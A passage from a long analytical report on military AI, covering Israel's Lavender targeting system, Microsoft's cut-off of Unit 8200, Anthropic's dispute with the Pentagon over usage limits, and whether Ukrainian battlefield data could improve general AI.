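In August 2025, +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database from that May. It showed that the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants, which would mean that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians, according to Common Dreams. If Lavender's list really contained 33,300 militants at its peak, the army believed it had killed only about a quarter of that number after 19 months of war. The database does not show how many of the civilians died in strikes prompted by Lavender. The civilian share would be lower if the dead included militants whom the army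 had not identified.

*NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) added testimony but little independent confirmation. Abraham and Szor say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles. Abraham was also the journalist behind the 2024 investigation. According to Balmer, one new detail is that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike.

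The directors see the army's estimates of civilian deaths as evidence that the killing was deliberate. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* disagrees, pointing out that an army must estimate the harm to limit it. Even B. told +972 Magazine that bombing a marked man remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The estimates show that commanders knew roughly how many civilians a strike might kill. Judging whether they killed civilians on purpose requires other evidence, including the limits they set and how often they cancelled strikes.

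A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. Genocide depends on particular acts and the intent behind them, so such a finding can be upheld or rejected without determining whether software nominated the targets. No court is known to have ruled on whether the Israeli army used Lavender lawfully.

### Whether any state treated the AI as the wrong

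The best-known objection to the use of AI itself came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has no power to impose penalties. On 5 April 2024, two days after the Lavender article, he said he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in crowded residential areas.

The United States had more leverage than any other government because it supplied many of Israel's bombs. Its national security spokesman, John Kirby, said Washington was looking into Israel's use of Lavender, according to UPI (2024). An Israeli army spokesman compared Lavender to databases "used in other militaries". Other disputes affected relations more that week. An Israeli strike on a convoy had just killed seven aid workers, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that this had further strained ties with the United States and other allies.

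Several governments went beyond words during the war, and they gave their reasons:

| State | Response | Stated reason | Step on the response scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, December 2023 | President Biden warned that Israel was losing international support | "Indiscriminate bombing" | 1. Protest |
| South Africa, December 2023 | Brought a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice | Alleged genocide | 2. Legal action |
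| United States, April 2024 | Said it was looking into the Lavender report | Reported use of AI in targeting | Below step 1 |
| United States, May 2024 | Held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs | Their possible use in crowded Rafah | 3. Denial |
| Britain, September 2024 | Suspended about 30 of some 350 arms export licences | Clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war | 3. Denial |
| Germany, August 2025 | Stopped approving exports of arms that Israel could use in Gaza | Israel's plan to take control of Gaza City | 3. Denial |

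The International Criminal Court also issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant in November 2024, over the alleged starvation of civilians and attacks on them. South Africa had filed its case at the International Court of Justice more than three months before the Lavender article appeared, so the article cannot have prompted it.

None of the measures at step three was a response to AI. The American decision concerned a type of bomb, the British one a risk of unlawful conduct, and the German one a planned offensive. The same reasons would have applied if analysts had drawn up every target list by hand. Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200 in September 2025 over mass surveillance, but a company's decision is little evidence of where any government draws a red line.

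American pressure may still have affected how Israel used Lavender. Some of the officers told +972 Magazine that the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb at home, partly because of that pressure. They also said that most homes were already damaged or destroyed, and E. attributed the change to a shortage of bombs. Even if American pressure contributed, it reduced the number of homes Israel bombed, and nothing indicates that Washington asked Israel to give up the software.

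On the night of 13 April 2024, ten days after the Lavender article was published, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. It said it was retaliating for the bombing of its consulate in Damascus.

The effects of the AI are hard to separate from those of human decisions about how to fight the war. People decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank, to raise the limit on civilian deaths and to bomb men at home. But the decision to target all ranks would have had much less effect without software, because the army could not have found tens of thousands of junior militants nearly as quickly. One officer defended the system by saying that an army at war has no time to investigate every target and must accept some errors.

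A government could reasonably have objected to that combination of loose rules and fast software. But it would have needed evidence that analysts had skipped the independent check the army says it requires, which was much harder to show than that a bomb had destroyed a family's home. The public evidence of skipped checks came from anonymous officers, and the army denied their account.

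## Commercial AI in war and the limits companies tried to set

Israel's army built Lavender and the Gospel itself but rented much of the computing behind its intelligence work from American companies. The Pentagon was bringing frontier models into its classified networks. Both militaries bought general-purpose AI through ordinary sales contracts, and a few of the sellers tried to forbid particular uses. Microsoft cut off an Israeli customer that had broken its rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its rules and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

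### What Israel's army bought

In February 2025, the Associated Press published usage figures from internal company data. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) found that in March 2024 the Israeli military used AI from Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, nearly 200 times as much as it had just before the Hamas attack. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13.6 million gigabytes) by July 2024. Its use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

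AP gave no starting amount for the 200-fold rise, so if the army barely used these AI services in peacetime, its wartime use could still have been modest. The army was already a big customer for storage, so AI was probably an addition to an existing relationship.

The Israeli army bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems said the army used Azure to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages. Officers could search for people giving each other directions, for example, then use the army's own AI systems to locate them. On this account, the army's systems and officers identified targets using evidence that the commercial software had prepared.

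Mistakes in the preparation can still lead to an air strike. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can make up text. AP could not tell which OpenAI models the army used, but one intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The army says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check the translations.

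The Daily Herald's *Concern grows as Israel uses US-made AI models during war*, a longer version of the AP story, describes a strike on a car in Lebanon in November 2023 that killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the previous three years, but that the error could have happened at any point, including when people in the target room decided to strike. AP spoke to six current and former members of the army and 14 current and former employees of American technology companies, but did not establish what share of civilian deaths the software caused. The army said its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy".

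OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military. About a year before the investigation, it had replaced a ban on military use of its products with terms that allow national security work in line with its mission. In the month the investigation appeared, Google dropped a promise not to use its AI for weapons and surveillance. Both changes came as armies were buying more AI.

### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

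In August 2025, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. It reported that Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects. After the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, engineers from both sides built a separate area in Azure that let the unit store the calls of millions.

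By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of that belonged to Unit 8200. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a later Guardian story, put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. At the same ratio, that would be about 140 million hours. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 70,000 years to hear it all, so the archive was useful only with software that could transcribe and search it.

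Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its services to collect civilians' calls. The army said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Microsoft's own review the next month.

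### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft had already said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it could not see what customers did with software on their own servers, or look into the Israeli government's cloud services from other companies.

The Guardian's article led Microsoft to hire the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September 2025 that the review supported parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled one unit's subscriptions to certain cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but the Guardian's sources identified it as Unit 8200.

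Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued, including cybersecurity, software, professional services, and Azure cloud and AI services such as translation. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of them.

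Microsoft's cut-off came too late to deprive Unit 8200 of the archive. The unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025) reports in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that the army's operations had not suffered. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the early transfer makes their account plausible.

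By May 2026 Israeli defence units had reportedly moved much of their cloud work from Microsoft to Amazon and Google. The Jerusalem Post reported that Microsoft and the defence ministry both wanted to renew their contract at the end of the year, but on a smaller scale and mainly for simple products such as desktop software.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which The National (2026) covered in early June 2026, left the September findings unchanged. Microsoft promised closer checks before signing national security contracts and pointed to a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The main gap, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), is that neither Microsoft nor its lawyers looked at the military's data. Microsoft says it was protecting a customer's privacy, but a company that won't look at the data depends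 on outsiders to find violations. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access.

Israel had partly protected itself against this kind of cut-off. Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion Israeli government cloud contract, Project Nimbus, in 2021. According to leaked documents described in The Wire, an Indian news site, the contract bars both companies from suspending Israel's service, even if their policies change or Israel breaks their terms. Microsoft had lost the bidding for Nimbus, so this ban did not apply to it.

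### The language model Unit 8200 built

Unit 8200 also began building software that no supplier could withdraw. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the unit was training a large language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Sources said the army wanted a tool that could answer questions about particular people from a mass of surveillance material. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has used it.

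Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who introduced himself as the project's leader, said in a lecture that the army had first looked at commercial models. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or to let the unit run it on an offline network. The available models handled formal Arabic but not the dialects Palestinians speak. After October 2023 the unit filled gaps in expertise with reservists from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

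OpenAI's refusal probably delayed the unit's work without changing its direction. The army later bought OpenAI's models through Azure anyway, and it would have needed its own model to handle the dialects even with OpenAI's help.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic had a closer relationship with its military customer than Microsoft had with Unit 8200. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first company to put a frontier model on the US government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) He said that the Pentagon and other national security agencies used Claude extensively for "mission-critical applications", such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. By his account, the American military was using Claude at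 the start of 2026 in much the same role that commercial AI played in Israel, but the statement does not link the model to any particular attack.

According to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for this work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". Fortune (2026) reported that the company enforced them through its contracts and through safeguards built into Claude. A user who asked for prohibited help might therefore be breaking the contract, and Claude might also refuse.

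In January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept it. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request*, officials reportedly threatened to cut ties and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to serve national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February.

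The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the things Anthropic prohibited. DW reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

Anthropic worried about what the word "lawful" would allow. Amodei noted that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and argued that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon's directive regulates but does not ban. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic believed the Pentagon's proposed contract language made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use. The two sides disagreed more about whether a supplier could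 write its own limits into the contract than about the uses themselves.

### The designation and the two courts

After the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in Pentagon systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September. The long deadline suggests that Claude was hard to remove quickly.

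Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. One was a 2018 procurement security law, which lets an excluded supplier go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic and criticised the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). As a result, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology,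 Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts and contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work. Other agencies could still use it, as could contractors on their other business.

In late August the California court blocked the government's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had alleged illegal retaliation in both lawsuits, while the government said the designation was lawful and based on national security. Axios expected the government to appeal.

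On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a security risk under the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In May, Katsas and Rao had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The two courts ruled on designations made under different laws, though Anthropic argues that the rulings conflict.

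On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, when the request was apparently still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a supplier's influence is a security risk

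The government's argument does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. An army that relies on Claude is limited by whatever Anthropic has trained the model to refuse, and it might discover a refusal in the middle of an operation. According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a commentary on a conservative legal site, the court accepted that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

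Microsoft's treatment of Unit 8200 gives this argument some support. Berger writes that private companies now hold "kill switches" over state programmes, and expects that security agencies may avoid private suppliers if companies use these switches often. After the 2025 cut-off, a military planner could reasonably worry that a supplier might turn off other services too.

Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing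 Pentagon demands. Before the designation, Amodei had objected that the government was treating his company as both a security risk and essential to national security. The government had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have forced Anthropic to supply the product that the government later called dangerous in the designation.

Every developer of a frontier model decides what the model will refuse, and can change that in the next version. If the government's argument treated this influence alone as a security risk, it would imply that the Pentagon could not safely buy a frontier model from anyone. The narrower argument about restrictions is easier to defend, since Anthropic had said openly that it would withhold Claude from some missions the Pentagon considered lawful. But limits written into a contract are also easier to plan around than vague ones. The Pentagon could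 have bought from a competitor without a designation, which added a ban on contractors using Claude in Pentagon work.

### What the limits achieved

| Who set the limit | What it ruled out | Means | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Direct, offline use of its model by Unit 8200 | Refused the request | The army bought OpenAI models through Azure, and the unit trained its own |
| Microsoft | Mass surveillance of civilians | Terms of service, then disabled subscriptions | Unit 8200 had apparently moved its archive already; most services continued |
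| Israel | Suspension of service by Google or Amazon | Reported clause in the Nimbus contract | Military cloud work moved towards both companies |
| Anthropic | Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans | Contract terms and safeguards in Claude | The Pentagon stopped buying Claude and ordered its removal |
| US government | Suppliers' limits on lawful military use | "Any lawful use" clause, then the designation | Claude is barred from Pentagon work unless the full court intervenes |

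Removing Claude was not going to remove frontier models from the American military, because each company controlled little beyond its own product. By late February 2026, before Hegseth's deadline passed, the Pentagon had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and was close to one with Google, Common Dreams reported, citing The New York Times. That same week, more than 100 Google employees asked their company for limits like Anthropic's.

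Microsoft acted under pressure from journalists, employees and investors. In the Anthropic dispute, by contrast, the US government penalised the company that wanted restrictions on military AI. Parnell's statement suggests that the United States could still have its own limits on autonomous weapons, but the government was unwilling to let a supplier enforce them.

Microsoft's Dutch servers also complicate the boundary proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats data centres that only run consumer services as acceptable. Unit 8200 kept its intercepted calls on a commercial cloud that also serves ordinary businesses. A rival could not have told from outside which customers were using the buildings, and even Microsoft said that some of what it learned came from newspaper reports.

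## Whether battlefield data and models improve general AI

Israel's army and the Pentagon both bought AI that companies had built for general use. Data and software moving from armies to AI companies would matter more for MAIM, the theory of sabotage. If MAIM concerns laboratories, a rival can ignore an army's drones unless they help a laboratory. But if combat footage and software improved frontier models, a database of tank pictures could become part of a destabilising AI project.

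Ukraine is the best place to look for feedback from battlefield AI to general AI, because it has an enormous archive of combat footage and has described in some detail how it uses it. So far the evidence mostly supports the claim that battlefield AI stays narrow, meaning that training software to find tanks improves it at little else. The claim is more likely to hold for the software inside drones than for the language models that armies are starting to use in planning.

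### What Ukraine collects

By the end of 2024, Ukrainian drone crews had sent 2 million hours of video to OCHI, which The Japan Times (2024) described as a nonprofit that gathers feeds from more than 15,000 crews. The army's own battle-management system, Delta, also takes in photographs, sound recordings and text. CSIS put the total at tens of terabytes a day. Analysts and software use this material to mark enemy positions on a digital map, which commanders and many ordinary soldiers can open on a phone or tablet.

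Raw video is of limited use for teaching software to recognise tanks until someone labels the tanks in it. In 2022, a group of volunteers, now the defence ministry's Avengers team, began labelling footage from fixed cameras beside main roads and trained software to follow Russian columns. The models lost much of their value when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and the columns stopped driving freely. The team had to adapt to drone footage, which showed smaller objects from unfamiliar angles.

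The Avengers dataset now contains 5 million labelled frames, most of them from Delta, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. At one frame a second, that would be about 1,400 hours of video, less than 0.1% of OCHI's archive. Labelling limits the training of Ukraine's detectors more than the supply of footage does.

Software trained on these frames checks more than 100,000 drone video streams a month in Vezha, Delta's video module. The ministry says the software detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's A1 centre for defence AI, gave the same percentage in The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), but for "enemy hardware", which leaves out soldiers. He said detection takes about 2.2 seconds. The 70 percent is hard to judge because neither account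 gives a false alarm rate, and software can detect more targets by also flagging more objects that aren't targets.

The ministry launched A1 in March 2026 with British support. According to the ministry's *Artificial intelligence in warfare*, A1's first priority is to turn battlefield data into predictions of what the enemy will do and models of how to respond. A1 also plans to develop AI for drones that fly without GPS, agents that help with procurement, audits and recruitment, and simulations in which arms makers can test designs.

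### The terms for firms and allies

Companies can train on the Avengers footage by sending their code to the ministry's platform, where the training takes place. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself".

The rule comes from Resolution No. 310, which the government adopted on 12 March 2026. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the law firm Asters, describes its terms. Ukrainian firms get a free, non-exclusive licence if they show they have no ties to Russia and are not under sanctions. Foreign defence ministries can join through a treaty or an access agreement. The resolution classes AI models developed under the scheme as military goods, so sending one abroad falls under export control.

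A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, holds ordinary and thermal images of aircraft and drones. The American data-analysis company Palantir helped build it. Developers use it mainly to build interceptors for Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June 2026, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

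Ukraine opened its training programme to allies in the same month as the resolution (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*). Britain was the first to join Avengers Labs, under an agreement that Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Zelensky signed in Kyiv on 24 August. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The companies will see anonymised footage, released after a delay to protect soldiers still at the front, and they can't download it. Britain offered its universities, researchers and technology companies in return. A defence source told Janes that Britain might use the data for "decision support" as well as for identifying targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data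 for target identification*).

Some footage has already reached the market by another route. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, began offering more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. In DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026), the company's chief executive, Peter Kant, described the video as labelled, checked and ready for training, but did not disclose who had supplied it. Watching it all once would take one person 250 years at 2,000 hours a year, so software probably did much of the labelling. Ukraine's ban on copying apparently doesn't apply to this collection.

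### Data, and how little computing it takes

Military AI could improve general AI through data, methods, computing hardware, money, and people and firms. Data is the most obvious of these channels.

The Avengers rules make it nearly impossible for frontier developers to use the footage, because they would have to bring it to their own data centres, which Resolution 310 forbids. Enabled Intelligence's video is not subject to this restriction, so it is a better test of how much combat footage could improve general AI.

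The example below estimates how much computing it would take to train an ordinary object detector on all 500,000 hours. It rests on four assumptions:

- The detector looks at one frame a second, which makes 1.8 billion frames.
- It needs 90 billion operations to process a frame. Ultralytics, which publishes several versions of the YOLO detector, lists 87 billion for the large version of YOLO11.
- Training goes through the whole collection ten times.
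- A frontier model takes 10^26 operations to train. California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025, uses this figure as its threshold, and estimates put some models above it by then.

Multiplying the first three gives 1.6 × 10^21 operations, about 60,000 times fewer than the frontier run. This underestimates the work of training, which also requires a backward pass through each frame to adjust the network, roughly tripling the total. The other rows in the table include this extra work and vary the amount of video.

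| Footage | Frames | Operations | Frontier run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 hours, 1 frame a second, no correction step | 1.8 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | 62,000 times |
| 500,000 hours, 1 frame a second | 1.8 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | 21,000 times |
| 500,000 hours, 30 frames a second | 54 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 | 690 times |
| OCHI's 2 million hours, 30 frames a second | 216 billion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 170 times |
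| Avengers' 5 million labelled frames | 5 million | 1.4 × 10^19 | 7 million times |

Few developers would use 30 frames a second, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The last row is closest to what Ukrainian firms do. One H200 data-centre chip could do that training in about four hours at its full rated speed, or perhaps a day in practice. Training drones to recognise tanks doesn't require a frontier data centre, so it gives developers no practice at running one.

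The comparison measures the size of the detector, though, and a larger model might learn more from the same video. A better measure for a general developer is how much the footage would add to what is already available. YouTube has said its users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Enabled Intelligence's collection equals less than one day of uploads, and OCHI's archive less than three.

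Combat footage could still be valuable if it showed things that ordinary video doesn't. Kant argues that it includes every kind of weather and terrain, and unpredictable situations that a simulation can't reproduce. He expects commercial customers to use it for delivery drones and for remote sensing, the analysis of images taken from the air or from space. These claims are modest and concern other kinds of aerial work.

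There is also reason to doubt that what models learn on the battlefield applies elsewhere. The Avengers team's roadside models lost much of their value within the same war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes this brittleness as a common failing of modern AI and gives the example of a targeting model, trained in forests, that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If a model's skill doesn't transfer from one battlefield to another, it is unlikely to transfer to unrelated tasks.

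The best evidence for civilian benefits comes from the British agreement. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes a pilot project that uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor for protecting military bases. The government says the system could later protect airports, prisons, railways and energy plants. If it works, war data will have improved civilian security, but through another narrow system.

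### Methods

Ukrainian engineers have mostly taken their methods from civilian AI. CSIS found that firms adapt open-source vision software because it is cheap and quick, and that they train small models on small datasets so they fit on inexpensive chips. The Avengers team also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. Frontier developers, by contrast, build one very large model for as many tasks as possible.

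Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that hears approaching drones and missiles, is an especially clear example of civilian AI being adapted for war. Its software came from Respeecher, a start-up that had been generating artificial voices for Hollywood. The industry's plans for improvement also borrow from civilian AI. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, wants standard tests for AI drones modelled on those developers use for large language models.

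Still, engineers in wartime have to solve some problems that makers of civilian products such as delivery robots also have. They must run recognition on a cheap chip, navigate without satellites, and retrain quickly when conditions change. Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough sound to recognise a new type of drone.

Secrecy makes such borrowing harder. Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones so that Russia can't copy it from the wreckage, and the encryption also hides it from civilian researchers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that armies' interest in AI will lead governments to restrict what researchers publish and where they travel. Such restrictions could slow general AI research.

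### Chips and money

Drones run on chips, such as the Jetson Orin, that companies designed for other uses. The best evidence of technology moving from military to civilian use is a second British-Ukrainian project, which will explore low-power AI chips for drones, robots and other autonomous machines. Better low-power chips would help civilian robots but do little for training frontier models.

Demand from drone makers is also too small to steer the chip industry. The Fourth Law's cheapest guidance module now costs $150, according to The Strategist. If Ukraine had put one in each of the 2 million drones it built in 2024, it would have spent $300 million, only part of it on chips. Megaspeed, the Singapore computing company, has spent 16 times as much on Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024.

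Military funding is larger but mostly pays for applications. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, gave Enabled Intelligence a contract to label data for training vision software. The contract is worth up to $708 million over seven years, or about $100 million a year. In September 2025 the UK government announced that Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and develop AI tools for the British military that had already been tested in Ukraine. Palantir makes software that helps organisations use data, and it does not train frontier models.

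Defence work could also improve general AI more indirectly, through labelling companies. Enabled Intelligence also has customers in healthcare, finance and energy, so a steady defence contract could help it build tools and a workforce that civilian AI developers then use. This is plausible, but the effect would be hard to separate from that of the far larger civilian demand for the same services.

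### People and firms

People have moved mainly from civilian to military AI. Tsvok and Dmytro Ovcharenko, the two heads of A1, came from the digital ministry, where they worked on Ukraine's national language model and Diia.AI, another state AI project, according to the defence ministry's *Defense AI Center "A1"*. Unit 8200 had relied on reservists from technology companies to build its language model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list military programmes drawing away civilian researchers as a risk to the field.

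These people can take their experience back to civilian work, and companies with both military and civilian customers can transfer it faster. Palantir has a small team in Kyiv that adapts its software to the needs of the front, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), and it earlier helped Ukraine clear mines and get children safely back into classrooms. The British deal shows that lessons from Ukraine spread through Palantir's products, though mainly to other armies.

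Applied Intuition may be a better candidate. The American company sells software for developing self-driving vehicles and is developing a drone for the British army with Ukrainian help. According to RBC-Ukraine, the drone had flown more than 200 tests by May 2026, and the company was waiting for the Ministry of Defence to decide on more funding. Cars and drones both have to recognise objects and predict how they will move, so the company could plausibly apply what it learns from one to the other. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

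### Robots, swarms and command software

The claim that battlefield AI stays narrow depends heavily on evidence about object detectors, but armies are already moving beyond them. Three newer kinds of system have a better chance of improving general AI.

One is the video model, which learns by predicting what comes next in a video. It doesn't need anyone to label the tanks, so OCHI's 2 million hours become usable. Some developers hope that such models will learn how objects move and respond when something acts on them, which robots also need to know. A large video model would also use far more computing than the detector in the worked example, so the gap in the table would shrink.

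Drone records would be especially useful if they included the pilot's commands, because robot developers are short of data that links actions to results. Video shows the camera turning left, and a flight log also shows what the pilot did to turn it. The defence ministry's account of Avengers Labs mentions only labelled frames. Unless Ukraine has kept the commands too, the archive is mostly a large amount of aerial video. That could help drones and some robots, but developers of general AI have other video to train on.

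Swarms could also be useful beyond the battlefield, because many civilian tasks require machines to divide up work when communication is poor. CSIS found only small-scale swarm experiments in Ukraine in 2025. The Russian drones that attacked in Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so they may simply have followed the same plan. Even a true swarm mostly has to work out position, timing and which drone hits which target, and warehouse robots could use those solutions more easily than a language model could.

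Command software is the most serious of the three, because it is often a general model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two examples demonstrated by 2024: Scale AI's Defense Llama and Chinese military researchers' ChatBIT. Both started from Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download. So far, these are more cases of militaries borrowing from civilian AI.

Once officers use such software every day, however, it can produce records that no civilian company has. An officer describes a situation, the model proposes a plan, the officer accepts or changes it, and the fighting shows how well the plan worked. Frontier developers want models that can plan over long periods under uncertainty, and these records would give them examples of real decisions and their outcomes. A1's work on predicting enemy actions could generate similar records.

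Whether the records would improve a frontier model depends on who may keep them. The Pentagon ran Claude on classified networks, which are designed to stop information from leaving, and a military would have strong reasons not to let a supplier train a public model on its plans. But a government could let a supplier train a separate version inside the network. If that work produced a better training method, engineers could use the method elsewhere even if every record stayed secret.

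### What would show feedback

A developer could in principle test whether combat data improves general ability by training two copies of a general model, one with some combat footage and the other with the same amount of ordinary drone footage. It would then compare them on tasks unrelated to war, such as steering a delivery robot or answering questions about unfamiliar videos. If the first copy did better on these tasks, that would show a general benefit. If it were better only at spotting armoured vehicles, the claim that the benefit is narrow would stand. The same design would work for command records, with planning tasks from business or science as the test. No developer is known to have published such a comparison.

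A rival government would probably have to rely on less direct signs, such as a frontier developer listing combat footage among its training sources, buying a Ukrainian drone-software company, or publishing a method its engineers first developed for an army. The clearest sign would be a contract that let a supplier train its general models on a military customer's records. Such terms are usually secret, but they can become public when the parties have a dispute, as Anthropic's and the Pentagon's did in 2026.

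## The November 2026 Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

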